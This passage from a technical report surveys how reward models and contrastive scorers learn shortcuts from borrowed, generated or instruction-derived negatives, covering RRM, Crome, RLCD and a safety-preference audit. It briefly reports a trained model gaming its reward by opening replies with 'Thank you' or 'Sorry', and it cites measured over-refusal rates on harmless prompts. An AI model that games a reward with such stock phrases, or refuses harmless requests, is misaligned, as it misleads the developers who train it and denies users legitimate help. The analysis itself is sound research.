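
Training on human-written negatives gave the best results on the adversarial test, unsurprisingly, since the same kind of writers produced the test. Training on generated negatives gave the best agreement with human ratings of real replies. Gupta and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to make the kinds of mistakes chatbots make, such as answering as the wrong speaker.

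### Classifiers that see only half the input

Having people write the negatives has its own risk, because their wording can reveal which answers are bad. The clearest evidence comes from natural language inference, a task in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In the largest datasets, crowd workers saw a premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind.

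Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. On SNLI, one of these datasets, it was right 67.0 percent of the time, compared with 34.3 percent for always choosing the most common label. Workers often wrote a contradiction by adding a word such as "nobody" or "no". They also wrote contradictions about cats, probably because many premises described photos of dogs.

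Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, found that a classifier of this kind did better than always guessing the most common label on six of ten datasets. On one, it reached 86.6 percent accuracy, above the best published result for a system that read both texts. They also describe earlier work on a test in which a model chooses the right ending for a four-sentence story. A classifier achieved the best result at the time by using the style of the two endings and ignoring the story.

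In the terms of Section 2, these classifiers use the response effect, which balances out in shuffled data. A scorer trained on random negatives therefore has to use the prompt, but it can succeed by matching topics. Specially written negatives can share the topic but may differ from good answers in style. A developer can check for such differences by training a scorer without the prompt. If it beats chance on new pairs, the responses alone contain information about the label.

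Text written by language models also contains traces of this kind. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers given no premise also succeed on hypotheses written by language models, and that a classifier trained on one model's hypotheses works well on another's. *When Hard Negatives Hurt* (2026) finds a related weakness in search when it compares wrong documents written by a language model with wrong documents from a real collection. The model-written documents were closer to the query by the usual measure of similarity, but the search model soon learned to reject them. After that they contributed almost nothing to training, while the real documents stayed difficult throughout. Many of the model-written documents were generic, vague or slightly off topic.

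Deleting the easy examples does not reliably remove the artifacts. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if every contradiction containing "no" is removed, the word then mostly indicates the other two labels. They recommend balancing such features across labels. A less drastic method gives less weight to examples that a classifier can solve from the hypothesis alone. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), this improved accuracy on SNLI by only 0.2 points, though a test set with the same artifacts is poorly suited to measuring the benefit.

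### Do harder negatives remove shortcuts?

*Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (2024) also studied the question, using images and captions. It planted shortcuts by adding easily recognised matching information to both, as if each photo and its captions carried the same serial number. It tested two models that match images with text, CLIP and VSE++, and concluded that contrastive losses are not enough to make a model learn everything in the captions that a task may need. The formula for the optimum helps to explain why. If the serial number identifies the match with certainty, a scorer that uses only the number can reach the lowest possible loss.

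*Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) finds that making the negatives harder can replace one shortcut with another, improving the representation of some features at the expense of others. It also shows in theory that a model can minimise InfoNCE while discarding some features of the input. The paper proposes a training method that reduces the problem by encouraging the model to use several features at once.

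The dialogue results in the table above show the same trade-off. When Sai and colleagues trained RUBER-Large only on adversarial replies, its accuracy on random replies fell from 82.4 to 64.0 percent. Every bad reply in training shared words with the conversation, so the scorer had no examples from which to learn that off-topic replies are bad. DEB lost only 2 points, perhaps because it was pretrained on far more conversations. Training on both kinds of negatives avoided most of the loss for RUBER-Large and all of it for DEB.

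### Hard negatives in search

In a modern search engine, a network turns each query and document into a list of numbers and ranks documents by how similar their numbers are to the query's. Shah, Badhe and Kathrotia (2026) explain in *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* that random negatives teach this network to separate broad topics but not to make finer distinctions.

Randomly drawn negatives stop being useful because the gradient of InfoNCE pushes down each negative's score in proportion to the probability the scorer currently gives it. If the true document scores 6, one hard negative scores 5 and 98 easy negatives score 0, the hard negative gets a probability of 0.23 and each easy one gets 0.0015. The hard negative has about 150 times the influence of any easy one, and more than all 98 combined. If the batch held only the easy negatives and the true document's score rose to 10,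 their combined probability would be about 0.004, and training would nearly stop.

Developers find hard negatives in several ways. A keyword search can supply documents that share words with the query but don't answer it, though Shah and colleagues warn that the model may memorise the quirks of the keyword formula. Another method, ANCE, searches with the model being trained, so the negatives become harder as the model improves. *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026), a survey, notes that some developers still begin with random negatives, because a model would not benefit from hard ones early in training.

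Another option, which takes less compute, is to fill each batch with similar examples. Merrick (2024), in *Embedding and Clustering Your Data Can Improve Contrastive Pretraining*, notes that developers already take each batch from a single dataset, partly to prevent what one team called "source-specific shortcuts". In a mixed batch, a model could reject an encyclopedia passage as the answer to a forum question by its style alone. Merrick also divided half a million search queries and their passages into ten groups by subject. Taking each batch from one group raised a standard ranking score on the same kind of data from 32.9 to 33.6. Across 15 test datasets, the average rose only from 39.2 to 39.5, and on a set of scientific claims the score fell from 57.7 to 55.8.

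Hard negatives can also bring back the response effect. *BindCLIP* (2026) trains a model to match drug molecules with the places on proteins where they bind, and adds molecules that closely resemble the right one. These molecules served only as negatives, which removed the balance of shuffled data. Training pushed them away from every protein, and they collapsed into a distant region of the model's representation. The paper adds a penalty to keep them near the molecules they resemble.

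### When a negative is actually correct

A *false negative* is a good match that the training data treats as wrong. The risk of drawing one at random depends on how specific the responses are. Sai and colleagues avoided short, generic replies when they drew their random negatives, and annotators who checked 500 of them confirmed that 95 percent were irrelevant.

Medical exam answers are much less specific to their questions. Mantha (2026), in *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained small networks to match exam questions with their answers. The 134,416 training questions had only 65,649 distinct answers, and 64.5 percent of the questions shared their answer with another question. The name of a common drug might be the correct answer to a hundred questions. It would then appear about three times in each batch of 4,096 questions, and ordinary InfoNCE would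 treat the other copies as wrong answers for each of those questions.

Mantha therefore excluded any negative with the same text as the right answer. This filter can't catch synonyms or different answers that are also correct. The study's comparisons vary other parts of the method, so they don't show how much the exclusion helped.

Repeated answers also create a shortcut. A baseline that ignored the question and picked the option that had most often been correct in training scored 28.1 percent, compared with 25.0 percent for guessing. The best trained model reached 46.0 percent. When Mantha paired questions with the options for other questions, accuracy fell to about chance, so the models did use the question. But the best model correctly answered only 34.9 percent of the questions with words such as "except" or "not", compared with 48.7 percent of the rest. The right answer to such a question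 is the false statement. Mantha suggests, but did not test, that the true statements look most similar to the question. If so, a model that scores association would pick one of them.

Occasional false negatives don't change the optimum when negatives are drawn at random, because $p(y)$ already includes responses that happen to be correct. False negatives are more harmful when a developer searches for hard negatives. The search looks for items close to the query, and *Beyond Topical Similarity* (2026) warns that many of those are good answers that nobody has labelled. This makes $q(y \mid x)$ large for good answers, which lowers their scores.

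Current methods try to keep the hard negatives and remove the false ones. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026) keeps the most similar negatives whose similarity to the query is less than 95 percent of the true match's. *RzenEmbed* (Jian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) drops negatives that are too similar to the true match and gives more weight to the harder ones that remain. Both filters rely on similarity computed by a model, which can't always separate a correct paraphrase from a plausible mistake. If "Sydney" is very close to "Canberra" in the model's representation, a filter may discard the most useful negative.

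*What Really Works for Universal Multimodal Embeddings?* (2026) compared three techniques under controlled conditions: filtering out false negatives, searching for hard negatives, and filling batches with similar examples. None gave consistent gains on its own. Filtering alone leaves too few informative negatives, and searching alone brings in false negatives. Using all three gave the best results, and removing any one made the model worse.

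### What carries over to preference scorers

The result about the optimum applies to any scorer because it depends on the loss and the data, not the network. A reward model trained only on good answers and negatives drawn at random from other prompts would learn which answers go with which prompts, and anything it learned about quality would be incidental. Methods such as *RRM* avoid this by adding these negatives to ordinary preference pairs.

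The tests for partial input should also carry over, since they check the data. They matter most when the good and bad answers come from different writers or different language models. False negatives are probably rarer in chatbot data than in medical exams, because most chatbot answers are long and specific. Refusals are an exception, because a polite refusal of one dangerous request is also a good answer to many others. Shuffling would therefore sometimes label a good refusal as bad.

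Advice about searching for hard negatives is less relevant to reward models. In a same-prompt pair, the rejected answer is usually on topic already, and a person has judged it to be worse, so the developer gets a hard negative with much less risk of a false negative. Search engines need elaborate methods to find hard negatives because nobody has judged most of their documents.

The size of the effects may not carry over to reward models. DEB had 110 million parameters, while the reward models in Section 3 mostly had billions and started from language models that could already follow a conversation. Search models also usually read the query and the document separately, which loses details such as negation, as Shah and colleagues explain, while reward models read the prompt and the response together. Reading them together doesn't by itself prevent the topic shortcut, since DEB did so too.

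Random negatives could be less harmful but also less useful when training starts from a stronger model. If a reward model can already tell that a Python function doesn't answer a request for a poem, it scores the two responses far apart from the start, and training on the pair hardly changes the network. The small reward model that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained only on same-prompt pairs already gave much lower scores to responses under the wrong prompt, whereas RUBER-Large lost the ability to recognise a mismatch when it was trained only on adversarial replies. Borrowed negatives would then be most useful when they come from similar prompts, where several of the reward models in Section 3 did little better than chance.

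## What does a reward model learn when the rejected answer is borrowed from another prompt?

Suppose an engineer makes borrowed negatives by shuffling the responses in a dataset, and a scorer has to rank a goldfish poem above a Python function under the goldfish prompt. Only fit to the prompt can lower the loss on such data (Section 2), but the scorer can judge fit well enough here by detecting that the poem mentions a goldfish. This *topic-matching shortcut* ranks almost every such pair correctly but does not help the scorer choose between two goldfish poems.

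Some developers therefore add borrowed negatives to ordinary preference pairs instead of training on borrowed negatives alone. They hope that length and style will predict the label less well in the enlarged dataset, so that the reward model has to rely on other features to predict people's choices.

### The causal argument behind RRM

The best-known method of this kind is RRM, short for "robust reward model", which comes mainly from researchers at Google DeepMind. *RRM* starts from a causal diagram of preferences. The prompt and the two responses together determine a *contextual signal*, which is how much better one response serves the prompt. The responses alone determine the *artifacts*, such as length, bold type and stock phrases. The contextual signal affects the label. The artifacts may affect it too, but ordinary training can't always establish whether they do. If the better response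 is always the longer one, a scorer that rewards quality and a scorer that rewards length predict the same labels.

To separate the two, the team brings in responses from other prompts and labels every pair by three rules:

- If both responses belong to the prompt, the original human label stands.
- If only one belongs to the prompt, that one wins.
- If neither belongs to the prompt, they tie.

The team shuffles the dataset twice, which gives each prompt its own two responses and four from other prompts. These six responses form 15 pairs: the original pair, eight pairs of an on-topic and an off-topic response, and six ties between off-topic responses.

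Many of these examples are too easy to teach anything, so the team filtered them. They trained an ordinary scorer on 700,000 preference pairs, ran it on half of the new examples, and kept only those where the predicted probability was at least 0.2 away from the label (1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie). By these figures, about 1.7 million of 4.9 million examples passed, so the scorer was wrong or unsure about roughly a third of them. Adding the original pairs gave 2.4 million training examples.

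Unlike most scorers in this report, the one in RRM takes the prompt and both responses together and predicts which response is better, without scoring either individually. Later work, described below, applied RRM's method to Bradley-Terry scorers.

### What RRM improved

*RRM* raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 80.61 to 84.15 percent with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model as the base. Accuracy improved most on the harder chat questions, from 51.54 to 65.57 percent, and rose from 78.54 to 83.90 percent on safety. It fell from 94.58 to 90.62 percent on reasoning, which the team tentatively attributes to artifacts having less effect on mathematics and code.

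The improvement on RewardBench's hard chat questions is difficult to interpret because Liu and colleagues took the off-topic pairs for RewardHackBench, the benchmark in their *HARVE* paper (Section 3), from the same part of RewardBench. In those pairs, the worse response answers a related but different prompt. Rejecting borrowed negatives is an easier version of the same task, so part of the improvement may come from better topic detection, with no change in how the scorer treats two on-topic answers.

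The effect on trained language models is more informative, because a policy's candidate answers are nearly all on topic. The team had Gemma write five answers to each prompt, used a scorer to pick the best and worst, and trained Gemma on these pairs with DPO. The table shows the results with different scorers. ODIN is an earlier method that separates length from quality inside the scorer. MT-Bench is a test of two-turn conversations, scored out of 10.

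| Scorer that chose the pairs | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted (%) | AlpacaEval 2, unadjusted (%) | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.27 | 33.46 | 41.07 | 2,416 |
| ODIN | 8.39 | 48.29 | 37.13 | 1,559 |
| RRM | 8.31 | 52.49 | 43.31 | 1,723 |
| RRM without ties | 8.44 | 51.73 | 43.24 | 1,722 |

RRM raised the length-adjusted win rate by 19.0 points but the unadjusted one by only 2.2. Its effect here was mostly to make the model write much shorter answers of similar appeal. ODIN, which corrects only for length, raised the length-adjusted win rate by 14.8 points, though its unadjusted win rate fell. RRM has a clearer advantage in best-of-64 selection, where its choices were 41 percent shorter than the ordinary scorer's and the unadjusted win rate still rose from 57.62 to 63.03 percent.

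### What the added labels leave open

None of the 14 added labels depends on which response people preferred. The preferred and rejected poems are both labeled better than the same four off-topic responses, and the ties don't distinguish between them either. Reversing every human label in the original dataset would leave the added examples unchanged before filtering. Everything the scorer learns about ranking two on-topic responses must therefore come from the original pairs. The added examples can only change which features the scorer uses to fit those pairs.

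The ties don't force the reward model to drop artifacts such as a preference for length, either. Suppose the longer response wins 60 percent of the original pairs, and a scorer gives 6.4 to a long goldfish poem, 6.0 to a short one and 0 to anything off topic. It scores every pair of off-topic responses as a tie, as the third rule requires, and ranks almost every borrowed pair correctly, with a loss of about 0.002. It also still gives the longer poem a 60 percent chance of winning, which matches the original pairs. The scorer can keep rewarding length when both responses fit the prompt because the ties only train it to ignore length when neither does.

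*RRM* includes a short proof that the augmented data remove any causal link from artifacts to the label. According to the proof, such a link would violate two independence conditions that the added examples satisfy. They satisfy these conditions because the researchers labelled them by a rule that ignores artifacts. But the augmented data also include the original pairs, whose human labels may still reflect a preference for longer responses.

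One of the two conditions is also weaker than it looks. It requires the artifacts to be independent of the label once both responses are fixed. Fixing the responses also fixes their lengths, so an artifact like length meets the condition whether or not people care about length.

A proof about labels can't show what a network learns, so the experiments with planted artifacts matter more. The team added the words "Sure, here is the response:" to a random 10 percent of the preferred responses, then trained an ordinary scorer and an RRM scorer on the altered data. Next they sampled 8 or 64 answers to each AlpacaEval 2 prompt, added the same words to a random 5 to 50 percent of them, and used each scorer to pick the best one. RRM picked answers with the planted words less often than the ordinary scorer. A second experiment, which planted bold type and an emoji in training and tested the emoji,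 had the same result.

Counting the pairs shows why this is plausible. In the original pairs, a response with the planted words always wins. In the borrowed pairs, each response wins four times under its own prompt and loses four times under other prompts. Across all nine pairs, the planted words are on the winning side only five times, or 56 percent. The test candidates all answered the prompt they were scored on, so the scorer had not just learned to ignore the phrase in off-topic text. The trained network did not fully exploit the loophole in the labels. A planted phrase has no connection with quality, so it is uncertain how far this result carries over to artifacts that are harder to separate from quality, such as confident wording.

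### Ties or off-topic negatives?

The last row of the table above comes from a scorer trained without the ties. It kept 18.3 of the 19.0 points on the length-adjusted test and did slightly better than the full method on MT-Bench. The off-topic negatives therefore produce nearly all of the gain in trained policies. *RRM* has no experiment with the ties alone, so they might have achieved much the same by themselves.

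A simple calculation suggests the opposite. Suppose a linear scorer has a bonus for matching the topic and a weight on being the longer response, and that the longer response again wins 60 percent of the original pairs. On those pairs alone, the best weight on length is 0.41. With eight borrowed negatives added for each original pair and a topic bonus of 6, the best weight on length falls only to 0.37, because the bonus is almost enough on its own to fit the borrowed pairs. Adding six ties per original pair instead would reduce the weight to 0.06, because the topic bonus can't help fit a tie between two off-topic responses.

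If the scorer can't yet recognise the mismatch, however, and so gives no topic bonus, the eight borrowed negatives reduce the weight on length to 0.04, slightly lower than the ties do. RRM's filter favours this situation because it discards pairs that the ordinary scorer already got right with confidence. The remaining pairs should include many in which a long, polished off-topic response had beaten, or nearly beaten, a plain on-topic one. The response lengths are consistent with this. The preferred response is the longer one in about 60 percent of the ordinary training pairs, but in the augmented data preferred responses are on average shorter than rejected ones. The filter may matter as much as the causal rules, though no experiment has separated their effects.

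### Refusals and unsafe answers

The second rule assumes that even a rejected response is an acceptable answer to its prompt. This is reasonable for most chatbot data, because a language model wrote the response for that prompt, but it fails for harmful requests. Suppose a user asks how to steal a neighbour's wifi, and people preferred a refusal to a set of instructions. In half of the comparisons that pair this prompt with a borrowed negative, the instructions are labelled the winner. If the losing response is a refusal of some other dangerous request, the label trains the reward model to score instructions for theft above a refusal. The third rule has a related fault, since it labels a safe and an unsafe response equal whenever both are off topic.

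*RRM* acknowledges both problems and suggests using a separate safety model to remove examples with an unsafe winner. The worst case must be rare in this dataset, because the collection devoted to safety supplied less than 4 percent of the pairs. A developer who trained mainly on safety data would encounter it far more often.

### Crome: edit the quality, borrow the prompt

In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) propose Crome, a method that drops off-topic negatives and keeps a version of the ties. They accept that a reward model can learn what relevance is from off-topic negatives, but object that it can't learn from them why one relevant answer is better than another.

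Crome gets that information from a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. For each prompt, Gemini lists five qualities that matter, such as accuracy or completeness. It then rewrites the rejected response to improve one of them, or the preferred response to worsen one, and changes as little else as possible. Each original and its rewrite form a new same-prompt pair in which the better response is known.

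Rewriting can introduce new artifacts, because a clearer answer is often longer. To counter this, the team puts both responses from a pair under an unrelated prompt and labels them a tie. A scorer that ignores the prompt would then get the same two texts once as a win and once as a tie, so its best prediction would be a 75 percent chance for the original winner both times. It can do better only by using the prompt. Only two of RRM's six ties reuse a pair in this way. The other four combine responses from two different prompts.

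Srivastava and colleagues trained ordinary, RRM and Crome scorers on UltraFeedback and compared them on RewardBench and on reWordBench, which alters RewardBench's texts with paraphrases, typing errors, irrelevant code and similar changes. These are the results with the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, in percent:

| Kind of scorer | Training | RewardBench | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | reWordBench |
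|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads both responses | Ordinary | 81.2 | 63.6 | 77.5 | 85.9 | 60.0 |
| Reads both responses | RRM | 82.5 | 71.1 | 74.7 | 87.3 | 64.7 |
| Reads both responses | Crome | 87.8 | 72.3 | 87.1 | 94.4 | 72.7 |
| Bradley-Terry | Ordinary | 79.1 | 58.9 | 69.3 | 91.2 | 61.5 |
| Bradley-Terry | RRM | 83.5 | 69.2 | 73.1 | 94.4 | 65.7 |
| Bradley-Terry | Crome | 85.5 | 65.8 | 84.1 | 95.7 | 69.8 |

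RRM beat ordinary training on both benchmarks, so its benefit doesn't depend on one team's data or on one kind of scorer. Crome did better still, with its largest lead in safety. Among the Bradley-Terry scorers, however, RRM beat Crome on hard chat. This would be expected if off-topic negatives mainly improve the detection of off-topic answers. All three methods scored between 74 and 75 percent on held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, so a developer using ordinary validation would have seen almost none of these differences.

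Crome has one advantage in this comparison, because it also uses Gemini to identify what makes an answer good, while RRM only reshuffles existing data. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced Gemini with a smaller open model, Crome's lead over RRM among the scorers that read both responses fell from 5.3 to 2.6 points on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 on reWordBench. The choice of rewriting model therefore accounts for at least half of the lead.

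In Crome, the version without ties did worse on both benchmarks than every version with them. This needn't conflict with RRM's result. Crome's edited pairs always put the improved text on the winning side, so any feature that accompanies the improvement becomes a shortcut, and only the ties counteract it. In RRM, the borrowed negatives are already balanced, so there is less for ties to correct.

Neither method makes best-of-n safe. Srivastava and colleagues measured how often the selected answer was harmful on a set of harmful prompts. With two candidates, the rate was between 32 and 33 percent for all three scorers. With 32 candidates, it rose to 42.1 percent for the ordinary scorer, 41.7 for RRM and 39.4 for Crome. Each scorer had more chances to pick a harmful answer when there were more candidates, and borrowed negatives slowed the rise only slightly.

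### Do these scorers overrate answers that are on topic but wrong?

A constant bonus for matching the topic is harmless in best-of-n, but a bonus that grows with how much of the prompt a response repeats is not. Asked for the capital of Australia, one model replies "Canberra" and another "The capital of Australia is Sydney". The second reply repeats more of the question, so a scorer that measures topical overlap could prefer the wrong answer.

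No published experiment appears to test this directly by comparing text scorers trained with and without borrowed negatives on answers matched for style. The reasoning part of RewardBench comes closest, since both solutions in a pair address the same problem and one is wrong. Results there are mixed. In RRM's own tests, accuracy fell by 4.0 points with the 9-billion-parameter model and by 2.2 points with a 2-billion-parameter one. Srivastava and colleagues tested three base models with both kinds of scorer, and RRM improved reasoning in five of the six comparisons. Any damage from the topic shortcut in such mixtures isn't large or consistent enough to show up in these averages.

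Training only on borrowed negatives can fail to teach a reward model human preferences. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained scorers for image captions without human preference labels. They kept a vision-language model frozen and trained only a small linear layer to score a real caption above a bad one. When every bad caption came from another image, the scorer got 99 percent of its training pairs right but did worse than the untrained model on a benchmark of human preferences. Training on bad captions made by changing one detail, such as a red fence to a blue one, did transfer to the benchmark.

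The same pattern held for reward models that score generated pictures. Training with rejected pictures borrowed from other prompts left accuracy at 52.7 percent, slightly below the 53.2 percent achievable by guessing from the label frequencies alone. Training on pairs of pictures that differed by one deliberate change raised accuracy to 56.0 percent.

Li and colleagues explain the failure with the InfoNCE optimum from Section 7. Training with randomly drawn captions produces a score that measures association rather than accuracy. An edited caption keeps the subject but changes a fact, so comparing it with the original tests quality. In their simplified model, this works even when some of the original captions are wrong. If 80 percent are right, the accurate version scores higher by $\log(0.8/0.2)$, about 1.4.

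The result shows that we can learn very little about a scorer from its high accuracy on borrowed negatives. It doesn't show that RRM has the same fault, because these scorers were not trained on the human preference pairs that RRM includes. The result is also relevant to a text reward model that the same researchers and two colleagues built without human labels. That model treats the real continuation of a web text as the good response and continuations of other texts in the batch as bad ones.

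Recent work on reward training has tended to use bad answers that are closer to the prompt. This is clearest for process reward models, which score each step of a solution. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) avoids random steps from other problems because they are often too easy to spot. Instead, it takes a later step from the same solution and presents it as the next one. That step is relevant and may be correct, but it comes too early, so the reward model can't catch it just by checking the topic. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) samples wrong answers to the same question from the model itself. If the question is so easy that the model keeps getting it right, the method introduces an error, for example by reversing a sign.

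A scorer may also get better at rejecting off-topic answers without any borrowed negatives. The *HARVE* method of Liu and colleagues uses examples the scorer misjudged to find directions in its internal representation that separate flawed legal and compliance answers from good ones. It then removes those directions from the final layer, without retraining the scorer. Although none of the examples was off topic, accuracy on the off-topic pairs rose for six of the eight reward models, in one case from 47 to 65 percent, and fell by at most about 3 points for the other two. Some of the original mistakes therefore probably had little to do with recognising the topic. The scorer may have detected that a response had drifted from the request and still scored it higher for its polish.

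## What do pairs with slightly different prompts teach?

In RLCD (Section 1), Yang and colleagues get bad answers that stay on topic by asking a model for them. They make two versions of each conversation by putting a phrase such as "harmless response" or "harmful response" in parentheses just before the assistant's next turn, and a LLaMA model with no alignment training continues both. They then remove the phrases and store the two continuations as a pair under the original conversation, with the "harmless" one as the winner. A scorer trained on about 40,000 such pairs supplies the reward for reinforcement learning.

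The two phrases should be worded as similarly as possible, because any unintended difference between them can also affect the responses. For harmlessness, the team wrote 16 pairs of phrases and drew one pair at random each time. They also attached the opposite phrase to the assistant's earlier turns to increase the contrast.

The usual alternative is to write two responses to an identical prompt and ask a language model which is better. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the answers of a 7-billion-parameter model trained with RLCD to those of the same model trained on a judge's labels:

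| Source of the other labels | Model that made the data | Harmlessness (%) | Helpfulness (%) | Story outlines (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge labels ordinary pairs | 7B | 84.8 | 85.4 | 78.5 |
| Judge labels ordinary pairs | 30B | 60.3 | 47.8 | 35.9 |
| Judge relabels RLCD's pairs | 7B | 86.0 | 86.3 | 88.8 |
| Judge relabels RLCD's pairs | 30B | 54.6 | 47.3 | 36.4 |

In the last two rows, both methods use the same texts, so only the labels differ. A small model could write a good and a bad response on request but could hardly tell them apart afterwards. The larger model judged responses well enough to remove most of RLCD's advantage. Human raters judged RLCD a little more favorably at that size, rating it equal to or slightly better than the judge's labels on ordinary pairs.

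### Traces of the instruction

After the developer deletes the instruction, the scorer sees one prompt and two responses, and has to work out which response came from which instruction. Write $p_+(y \mid x)$ and $p_-(y \mid x)$ for the probability of a response under the positive and negative instructions. The derivation in Section 7 then gives the best possible scorer:

$$r^*(x,y) = \log\frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)} + s(x)$$

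Anything more common under the positive instruction raises the score, whether or not it makes the response better. If 40 percent of the "polite" responses and 5 percent of the "rude" ones open with "Sorry", that opening adds $\log 8$, or about 2.1 points, to the score, other things being equal.

In early experiments by Yang and colleagues, the trained model quickly learned to raise its reward by starting most responses with "Thank you" or "Sorry". They then removed many of the references to politeness from the phrases in their prompts. In another experiment, where the phrases mentioned only harmlessness, the model often gave replies unrelated to the conversation. Irrelevant replies are rarely harmful, and GPT-4 still judged these models less harmful than the judge-trained ones 80 percent of the time.

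Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*, computed this log-ratio directly from the language model's probabilities for each response under each instruction. They wanted to check RLCD's labels, since the positive instruction doesn't guarantee the better response. They justify the formula with a hypothesis about individual words, but the difference between two responses' log-ratios also equals the difference between the scores a perfectly trained RLCD scorer would give them.

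Their results suggest that such a scorer may generalise poorly to other pairs. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the log-ratio matched human judgements on 79.4 percent of pairs that the model had written under the two instructions, but on only 51.0 percent of pairs from an existing safety dataset, about the same as guessing. RLCD's trained scorers have a similar weakness. On human-labelled pairs about harmlessness, their accuracy was 52.4 percent with data from the 7B model and 55.9 percent with data from the 30B model. They did better on helpfulness, at 64.4 and 66.7 percent.

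Such a scorer still improves a language model, probably because the untrained model's responses vary a good deal in how harmful they are, so a reward that measures little else can make them less harmful. The human-labelled pairs may differ in subtler ways.

The log-ratio is useful for weighting pairs. GPT-4 preferred the positive response in 35 percent of the safety pairs with a log-ratio gap between 0 and 10, and in 80 percent of those with a gap above 30. Liu and colleagues train with DPO and require a larger difference in implicit reward for pairs with a larger gap. Their 7B model beat RLCD's on 43 percent of safety prompts and lost on 25 percent. But this weighting can't filter out stock phrases, because a phrase that reveals the instruction also widens the gap.

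### Negatives that ignore part of the request

The hidden instruction can also be an altered version of the user's request. *STAIF* (Hong, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) starts with requests that contain an average of 7.8 constraints. A strong language model writes one response to the full request and one to each of three altered versions, which remove half of the subjective constraints (such as "in an encouraging tone"), remove all of them, or reverse their meaning. *STAIF* stores all four responses under the full request, with the first as the winner.

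Unlike in RLCD, the stored prompt contains the constraints that the winning response followed, so the scorer can check the response against them. The same language model writes the winning and losing responses, so its general style doesn't predict which one wins. But responses written to satisfy more constraints always win, and they may be longer or more elaborate. No losing response also appears as the winner for the altered prompt that produced it.

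Training on these comparisons did improve instruction-following. The table shows the share of prompts on IFBench for which a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model met every constraint. The constraints in this test differ substantially from those in the training data:

| Training | IFBench (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 24.4 |
| Imitating good responses | 29.2 |
| One negative per prompt | 34.0 |
| Three negatives per prompt | 38.4 |

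A second stage of training, which rewards the model for meeting constraints that a program can check, raised the result to 44.2 percent. Each figure comes from a single run, and the experiments don't compare these negatives with ordinary bad answers to the full request.

### An audit that kept the instructions

Most datasets don't record which instruction produced which response, so nobody can check how well the instruction predicts the label. Lyu and Rahmani (2026) recorded the instructions in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*. They had a Qwen model answer 3,020 prompts under three instructions. The "direct" instruction asked for a complete answer, the "cautious" one asked the model to refuse if the request could cause harm, and the "guardrail" one told it to decline anything that touched a sensitive subject, even for education or fiction.

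The labels came from facts that a Llama model recorded about each prompt and response, not from the instructions. These facts included whether the user asked for a method and whether the response was a refusal. Eight fixed rules turned the facts into verdicts, and a ranking of the verdicts determined which response was better. After selection, 465 pairs remained.

The guardrail response was the rejected one in 346 of these pairs and the preferred one in 75. The other 44 pairs compared a direct response with a cautious one, and the direct response was preferred in 30. A scorer that could detect only which instruction produced each response, and ranked direct above cautious above guardrail, would therefore order 376 pairs (81 percent) correctly. In RLCD the figure is 100 percent by construction.

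Much of this probably comes from whether the response refuses, rather than from incidental wording. Refusals lost in 375 of the 465 pairs, so a scorer that penalised every refusal would also reach 81 percent. The labels are meant to teach whether to refuse a given request, but a scorer that ignores the request would learn to penalise refusals in general. On the 183 pairs about sensitive subjects, refusing was right 90 times and wrong 93 times, so the scorer has to use the prompt there.

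Lyu and Rahmani trained a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on the pairs with DPO, five times with different random seeds. On average, it refused 40.8 percent of harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 85.0 percent of toxic prompts. Without the same measurements from before training, we can't tell how the pairs changed these rates.

A second experiment is more informative because it keeps the texts the same. The team trained the model on 443 of the pairs, once with the rule-based labels and once with labels from the same Llama model acting as a judge, which reversed the preference in 93 pairs. The model refused 40.5 percent of harmless prompts when trained with the rule-based labels and 45.6 percent when trained with the judge's, while refusals of toxic prompts hardly differed. So the labels affected refusals even though both training sets contained the same traces of the instructions.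 The experiment doesn't show whether either model learned to recognise those traces.

In a comparison with human annotators on 200 prompts, the Llama model never missed a request for step-by-step instructions, but it recorded one 43 times when there was none. On a sensitive subject, that mistake can make the rules count an unjustified refusal as justified.

### The same response under two prompts

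A developer can avoid predictive traces by making each response right under one prompt and wrong under another. With the rhyming and free-verse goldfish poems from Section 3, the scores might look like this:

| | Rhyming poem | Free-verse poem |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt asks for rhyme | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| Prompt asks for no rhyme | 2.0 | 2.5 |

The rhyming poem scores 2.0 points higher under the first prompt than under the second. As Section 2 showed, the response effect cancels in this comparison but the prompt effect does not. The prompt effect accounts for 0.5 of the 2.0 points here. Using both poems under both prompts removes it too:

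$$\big[r(x_1,y_1) - r(x_1,y_2)\big] + \big[r(x_2,y_2) - r(x_2,y_1)\big]$$

Each prompt and each response appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so their separate effects cancel and only the fit between prompt and response remains. In the example, the sum is 2.5 + 0.5, or 3.0. A scorer that ignores the prompt always gets a sum of zero.

*RMGAP* extends this test to four responses. It contains 1,097 items on chat, writing, reasoning and safety. For each item, language models write four responses that differ in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. Given all four, another model writes a new prompt for each response that is meant to make that response the right one. Each prompt also has two paraphrases, for a total of 12 prompts per item.

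In one item, all the responses define armed robbery. One prompt comes from someone drafting legal documents, and the right response is a short, formal definition. Another comes from someone preparing a safety workshop for teenagers, and the right response is long and chatty.

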